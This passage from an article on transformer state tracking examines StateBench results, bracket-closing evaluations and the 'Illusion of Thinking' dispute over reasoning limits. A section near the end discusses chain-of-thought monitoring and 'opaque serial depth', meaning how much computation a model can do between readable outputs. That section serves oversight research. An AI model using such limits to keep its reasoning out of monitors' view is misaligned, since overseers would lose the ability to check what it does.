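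All the models did well on r-trivial problems except a 275-million-parameter Transformer, which fell to chance on inputs longer than those in its main training. On aperiodic problems, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, and every model did worse on longer inputs. On general finite problems, every model scored at chance at every length.

This failure is hard to see in general benchmark scores. According to *Olmo Hybrid*, the long-context versions of the two large models scored 64.0% and 65.2% overall on BIG-Bench Hard.

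### Frontier models

The last experiment used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which all came out in September 2026. These models had to write the final state themselves.

All four models did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On soluble and general finite problems, accuracy declined as the inputs grew and reached chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. On the hardest problems, accuracy was close to zero. A typical prompt in the dataset has 49 assignments in about 1,250 tokens. At that rate, 10,000 tokens would hold a few hundred assignments and 64,000 would hold a few thousand.

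The paper does not state how much the models could reason before answering, how many tokens they could write, or whether they could run code. These settings could greatly change the scores. For example, a model with a code interpreter could write and run a short program for most of these problems. By comparison, Altabaa and colleagues list the reasoning setting for every model and ran GPT-5 both without reasoning and at medium effort.

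The results also do not cover models released since September, so they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

### The same problem in different words

StateBench presents every problem in six formats. In the examples below, each line describes the same step.

| Format | Copying one value |
|---|---|
| Integer code | `a <- c;` |
| Spreadsheet | "Copy the current contents of cell C1 into cell A1." |
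| Painted cubes | "Paint cube 1 the same color as cube 3." |
| People in rooms | "Alice moves to Carol's current location." |
| Status lights | "Set light A to the color currently displayed by light C." |
| RULER | "The special magic number for hollow becomes the number currently assigned to golden." |

The last format copies the style of RULER, a test of long inputs, and scatters the updates among unrelated prose. It was still much easier for the open models than the spreadsheet format. On r-trivial problems, small models scored close to perfect with RULER wording but close to chance with spreadsheet wording. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer inputs in the RULER format.

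The answer is the same in every format, so the algebra cannot explain these differences. One possible reason is that values are easier to look up in RULER, where they are given in almost the same wording as the question, whereas a model has to connect "Enter 8 in cell A1" with "cell A1 contains".

The scores for the open models above are from whichever of the six formats gave the best result. Their failure on general finite problems is therefore more convincing, because they failed in all six formats. Their good scores on the easier tiers, however, overstate how well they would do with an arbitrary wording.

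### Sensitivity in real code

To test whether ordinary programs contain this kind of state tracking, the researchers measured sensitivity in CRUXEval, a benchmark of Python functions with given inputs and outputs. They traced each function's execution on its input and unrolled the loops into a sequence of steps. The results had two peaks. In many programs, few steps could affect the output, while in many others almost every step could.

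Sensitivity that grows in proportion to length is a sign that a word problem lies above the aperiodic tier. The researchers conclude that such state tracking matters for understanding real code.

That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A loop that adds up a list is highly sensitive, since changing any number changes the total, yet it requires only addition. Median sensitivity is also nearly the same in the soluble and general finite tiers, at 0.76 and 0.75. We therefore cannot determine from sensitivity how many real programs need the hardest kind of state tracking.

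### How well the theory predicts the scores

Models generally did worse on the higher tiers, as the theory predicts. But the frontier models' scores dropped between the aperiodic and soluble tiers. The TC0 limit lies between the soluble and general finite tiers, so it does not explain the models' failures on soluble problems.

Sensitivity fits the frontier models' results better, since it rises sharply exactly where their scores drop. However, the experiment does not distinguish sensitivity from accumulated errors, which would produce the same pattern because a mistake persists through additions and swaps but not through overwrites.

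Having too few layers may explain the results of the small Transformers trained on general finite problems. The line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to trained networks implies that a network needs about 23 layers to track 256 updates of a non-solvable group, and a network with 275 million parameters may have fewer.

Other results fall well short of what the architecture allows. The trained Transformers failed on longer r-trivial problems, which even fixed-precision softmax attention can solve at every length. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can in principle solve every general finite problem, but the trained networks eventually failed too. Olmo Hybrid contains such layers and was still at chance on the shortest general finite problems, so its failure is more likely due to training than to limited expressivity.

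## What can an evaluation conclude from a failure or a success?

A failure shows that a model gave wrong answers under particular conditions, and it usually has several possible causes. If a model that answers without reasoning first cannot close 40 nested brackets, the architecture may be the limit, but weak training, an unhelpful prompt, tokenisation and a short output limit are all more plausible causes, and an evaluator can test for each of them. Successes are ambiguous too, because a model may be using a shortcut that works on short or shallow strings and fails on harder ones.

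### Forty open brackets

Suppose an evaluator shows a model strings of round, square and curly brackets, each with 40 brackets still open, and asks it to write the closing brackets without reasoning first. The model gets most of the strings wrong.

Theory gives little reason to blame a failure on too few layers. Two layers are enough to close brackets nested up to any fixed depth, and large language models have dozens. Tracking a ball under five cups is harder for a Transformer, but Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs only 29 layers for 40 swaps.

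| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One pass cannot compute the answer at this length | Vary length, nesting and algebraic level separately; fine-tune; allow written steps | Accuracy falls where theory predicts, fine-tuning does not help, and written steps do |
| Training did not find a solution | Fine-tune on direct answers, then test on new strings | Accuracy rises, but only after many examples |
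| The prompt did not bring out the ability | Change the wording and format; add solved examples | Some versions work without further training |
| Tokenisation obscured the brackets | Put spaces between brackets, or replace them with words | Accuracy rises on the same strings |
| The output limit was too short | Raise the limit, or ask only for the last bracket | Answers had stopped at the limit |
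| Small errors added up | Score each bracket and record the first error | Most brackets are right but few whole strings are |

Fine-tuning is the most informative test of what the layers can compute. If a fine-tuned model correctly closes the brackets in new strings of the same length, its architecture is sufficient for that length. A failure doesn't show that the architecture is insufficient, because training failed even on eight-bit Parity, which a small Transformer can compute. If a model does better when it writes out its steps, the task may be beyond what one pass can compute, or the model may have learned it only in step-by-step form.

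Varying length and nesting separately helps identify why a model fails. For example, an evaluation can use a long, shallow string of 400 symbols with at most five brackets open at once, and a short, deep string of 40 opening brackets. If the model fails only on the long string, nesting is not the problem. Similarly, if a model fails a state-tracking task that rearranges five objects, and also fails when every update simply overwrites a variable, the algebraic difficulty of rearrangement cannot be the explanation.

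Letting the model run code tests whether it can write a correct program, not what it can do in one pass. If it writes a correct bracket-matching program, it has learned the rule, and its failure without code was in applying the rule.

### Prompts, tokens and limits

Changing the prompt can affect accuracy as much as changing the model. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply 7,869 by numbers of varying length. They also tried a prompt that told it to write each number as a polynomial, so that every digit came with its own power of x. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. An evaluator who had used only the ordinary prompt would have underestimated Flash.

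*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* recommends testing several formats because wording also strongly affected StateBench scores. No sharp line separates an ability that a prompt failed to bring out from one that training never produced. A model that succeeds once its prompt includes a dozen solved examples probably already had the ability, while one that needs fine-tuning on 100,000 examples probably learned it during the fine-tuning.

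Tokenisation matters because a language model receives text as tokens, which can each contain several characters. A common run such as `))` can become a single token. The model must then have learned how many brackets each token contains, and the same bracket may appear in different tokens at different places. Putting spaces between the brackets usually prevents them from being merged into one token. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), a study of long tasks, used common five-letter words and integers of at most two digits to reduce tokenisation errors. It did not report this precaution as a measurement of how much tokenisation matters.

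An output limit can by itself cause a model to fail. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, limited direct answers to 32 tokens on several benchmarks. That is enough for a number or a letter, but a model that writes one token per bracket could not finish a list of 40 brackets.

All-or-nothing scoring can also make a fairly reliable model look incapable. If a model closes each bracket correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it closes all 40 brackets in a string correctly only about 45% of the time.

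### What a success leaves open

Suppose the model closes every string correctly. If the strings contain only opening brackets, it just has to reverse the list and replace each bracket with its partner. It never has to work out which brackets are already closed. Strings that include completed pairs, such as `[ ( ) { } (`, would test that.

Shallow nesting allows another shortcut, because a network that keeps separate counts for five levels can be perfect up to depth five and fail at six. In a multiple-choice test, if the wrong options have the wrong number of brackets, a network can find the right one just by counting, so all the options should contain the same brackets in different orders.

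The model may also have seen the answers before. Kurtulush notes that scores of up to 95% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, may partly reflect exposure to the questions in training. Generated puzzles reduce this risk but do not remove it, because a model may have memorized the standard solution to a famous puzzle. Raju and Netrapalli labelled the pieces of one such puzzle in random order to prevent recall.

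Finally, a commercial model may generate hidden reasoning or call a program before it answers. If it does, its success is weak evidence of what a single forward pass can do.

### From a theorem to a particular model

Theorems about Transformers usually concern the worst inputs at unlimited length, whereas an evaluation samples inputs at a few lengths. For one theorem, it is possible to calculate how much this matters. Chen, Peng and Wu's unconditional result on composing functions covers a network with L layers, H attention heads per layer, d numbers per head and p bits per number. The network must fail to compose L functions in sequence if

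H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the prompt length. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. Kurtulush calculates that the theorem then guarantees a failure only for prompts of about 10^(10^34) tokens. It therefore cannot explain any failure that an evaluator could observe. The TC0 bound does not specify a length at all.

Kurtulush still found that writing out steps had a large effect at ordinary lengths, in tests of three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a harder set. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B went from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K. As problems needed more steps, accuracy stayed roughly constant if the model wrote the steps out but fell if it didn't. The gain on multiple-choice knowledge questions was at most 4.6 points.

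Kurtulush labels GSM8K P-complete, which means as hard as any problem with a polynomial-time algorithm. That label doesn't fit, because GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and a fixed number of arithmetic operations is in TC0. Writing out the steps does help, but the circuit bounds don't explain why. The models probably never learned to do the whole calculation in one pass.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

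In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) started a well-known dispute over what a failure means. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

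Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 samples of each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Close to that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were far from the token limit. Supplying the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), took the results as further evidence that such models do not reason reliably beyond their training data.

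Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised three main objections:

- The River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain rules, has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three. The original test included such cases and counted them as failures.
- Listing the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi can exceed the output limit. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short.
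- When asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate.

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues' revised version restricts that puzzle to fewer than six pairs. The output limit explains much less, as comparing the two papers' figures shows.

| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens, at 10 per move | Where errors began |
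|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 | around move 40 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 | around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 | before move 50, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 | over the limit |

With 8 or 10 disks, the models made mistakes long before they could have run out of space. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well below the limit and suggests the models misjudged how much they could write. Such a misjudgment might explain an answer that stops early, but not an illegal move near the beginning. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

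Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that output length was no longer a constraint, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four people. This case is easier than the number of pairs suggests, because one can repeatedly send two pairs across and bring one back, which takes 197 crossings. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three.

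Shojaee and colleagues' best remaining evidence of poor planning was that the models they tested mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Output limits or accumulated errors are unlikely to explain failure on such a short solution. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so the failure doesn't generalize to all reasoning models.

The circuit bounds do not explain the Hanoi failures either. The models could write intermediate steps, and the move number alone determines which disk to move. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so move 12 uses the third-smallest disk.

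### Planning and carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the models had the right plan but made mistakes carrying it out. In their own test, which requires no planning, a model receives a list of words with a number for each and then has to keep a running total as it reads a series of words.

Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps in one turn, although adding up any number of values is in TC0. Its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. Models that answered without reasoning became less accurate as the task went on, and more so when the researchers put mistakes into the earlier conversation. Reasoning models did not have this problem.

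This would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues consider following logical steps part of reasoning, so they see that result as evidence of a reasoning limit. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "reasoning" means.

Raju and Netrapalli show how a gradual build-up of errors can look like a sudden collapse. They assume that a model's internal vector drifts from the correct one by an amount that grows with the task's length c, and that the model makes an error when the drift passes a threshold. Accuracy is then

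a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of directions in which an error can occur, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. For q = 2 this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400, although the model uses the same method throughout.

The formula fitted most results from about 200,000 prompts across three models and eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt prescribed a method. The good fit shows that a steep drop in accuracy is weak evidence of a fundamental barrier. It does not prove that drifting attention causes the errors, especially since a different assumption about how the drift grows fitted about equally well.

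Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call made one move, and the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree. The chance of choosing the right move is then

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. Small models that did not reason before answering were good enough.

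This is a success of the whole system, in which an ordinary program divided the task into moves and passed the position from one model call to the next. The result shows that language models can make single moves reliably enough for voting to correct the errors, but not that one model can keep track of a million moves in a single response.

The 2025 results support the narrow conclusion that the reasoning models tested could not reliably list a few hundred correct moves in one answer. They do not establish a permanent limit. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the general design with nine adjustable puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro.

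### What tests without written reasoning measure

Turning off written reasoning tests what a model can do without intermediate text to read back, but it doesn't limit the model to a single forward pass. As Kurtulush notes, a model that writes m tokens makes m passes. A model that closes 40 brackets can read each one it has written before choosing the next, so asking only for the last bracket is a stricter test. In Kurtulush's programming test, the model could write up to 256 tokens of code, which left room for intermediate steps in the code itself.

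Such tests matter for safety because people can monitor a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much step-by-step computation an architecture allows between readable outputs. They count the simple operations in the longest chain, however much work runs in parallel. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding 1,024 numbers counts as ten steps.

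The calculated upper bound for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations for an input of T tokens. At the model's maximum input length, this is 11,662, only 140 more than for 1,024 tokens. These are elementary operations rather than steps of reasoning, and a more efficient arrangement might need fewer.

With recurrent layers, the bound can grow in proportion to the input length. Turning off written reasoning would then restrict the model much less. Linear recurrent layers should raise the bound less than nonlinear ones, because merging their steps in pairs shortens the chain of sequential steps.

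Opaque serial depth depends on which outputs count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting a model's tokens as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, if it has no extra outputs without meanings learned this way, and if nobody has changed it to treat the tokens as another kind of data. A developer can apply this rule before training.

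By this measure, the serial computation that open-weight models can do between readable tokens has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the figure for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that pass internal vectors from one token to the next could greatly increase this serial computation.

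The number describes what the architecture permits, but a trained model tested with a given prompt can fall far short of that, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it failed at four additions. The number also doesn't indicate whether the written reasoning is clear or honest. Sheffield and colleagues recommend using it alongside direct tests.

### Do the limits matter in practice?

Many applications need an immediate answer, for example to classify a message or complete a line of code, and written steps take time and cost money. Kurtulush's results show how much accuracy a model can lose by answering directly. A model also cannot devote all its layers to one subtask, so its real capacity may be much lower than a construction suggests. The limits do have a benefit, because a sufficiently long serial computation has to pass through text that a person or another model can read.

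Real inputs are finite, and every few extra layers double the number of updates a Transformer can follow. A model that can write out intermediate steps is not confined to TC0, and one that can run code can hand the whole calculation to a program. Most of the failures discussed here occurred on tasks and at lengths where the theorems allow success, so better training, prompts or error correction could fix them without a new architecture.

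The theorems seem less useful for explaining why a model got a particular score than for predicting which tasks will eventually need written steps as they get longer, or for judging how much a model could compute without writing anything down. Those predictions hold only while the model remains a fixed-depth Transformer.

### What a careful report should state

For a bracket or state-tracking test, a report should include:

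- how the evaluator generated the inputs, with their lengths, nesting depths and kinds of update;
- the exact prompts and formats, and how the tokeniser split the input;
- whether the model could reason before answering, including in hidden text, or run code;
- the output limit and the share of answers that reached it;
- accuracy at each size, the number of trials, and where the first errors occurred;
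- the assumptions of any theorem it cites, such as the type of attention, the precision and whether TC0 ≠ NC1.

The number of trials matters even when every attempt fails. A model with an 11% success rate would fail all 25 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests, so 25 failures do not show that a model's success rate is zero.

A justified conclusion about the 40 brackets might read: "With reasoning and code turned off, the model closed 6 of 200 strings with 40 open brackets, compared with 196 of 200 strings with 10. Adding spaces between the brackets, trying four other prompts and raising the output limit made little difference. After fine-tuning on direct answers, the model closed 188 of 200 new strings." These invented results would show that the architecture can do the task at this length and that the original training had not produced a reliable method. They would not show how the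 model performs at 80 brackets, or when it can write out its steps.
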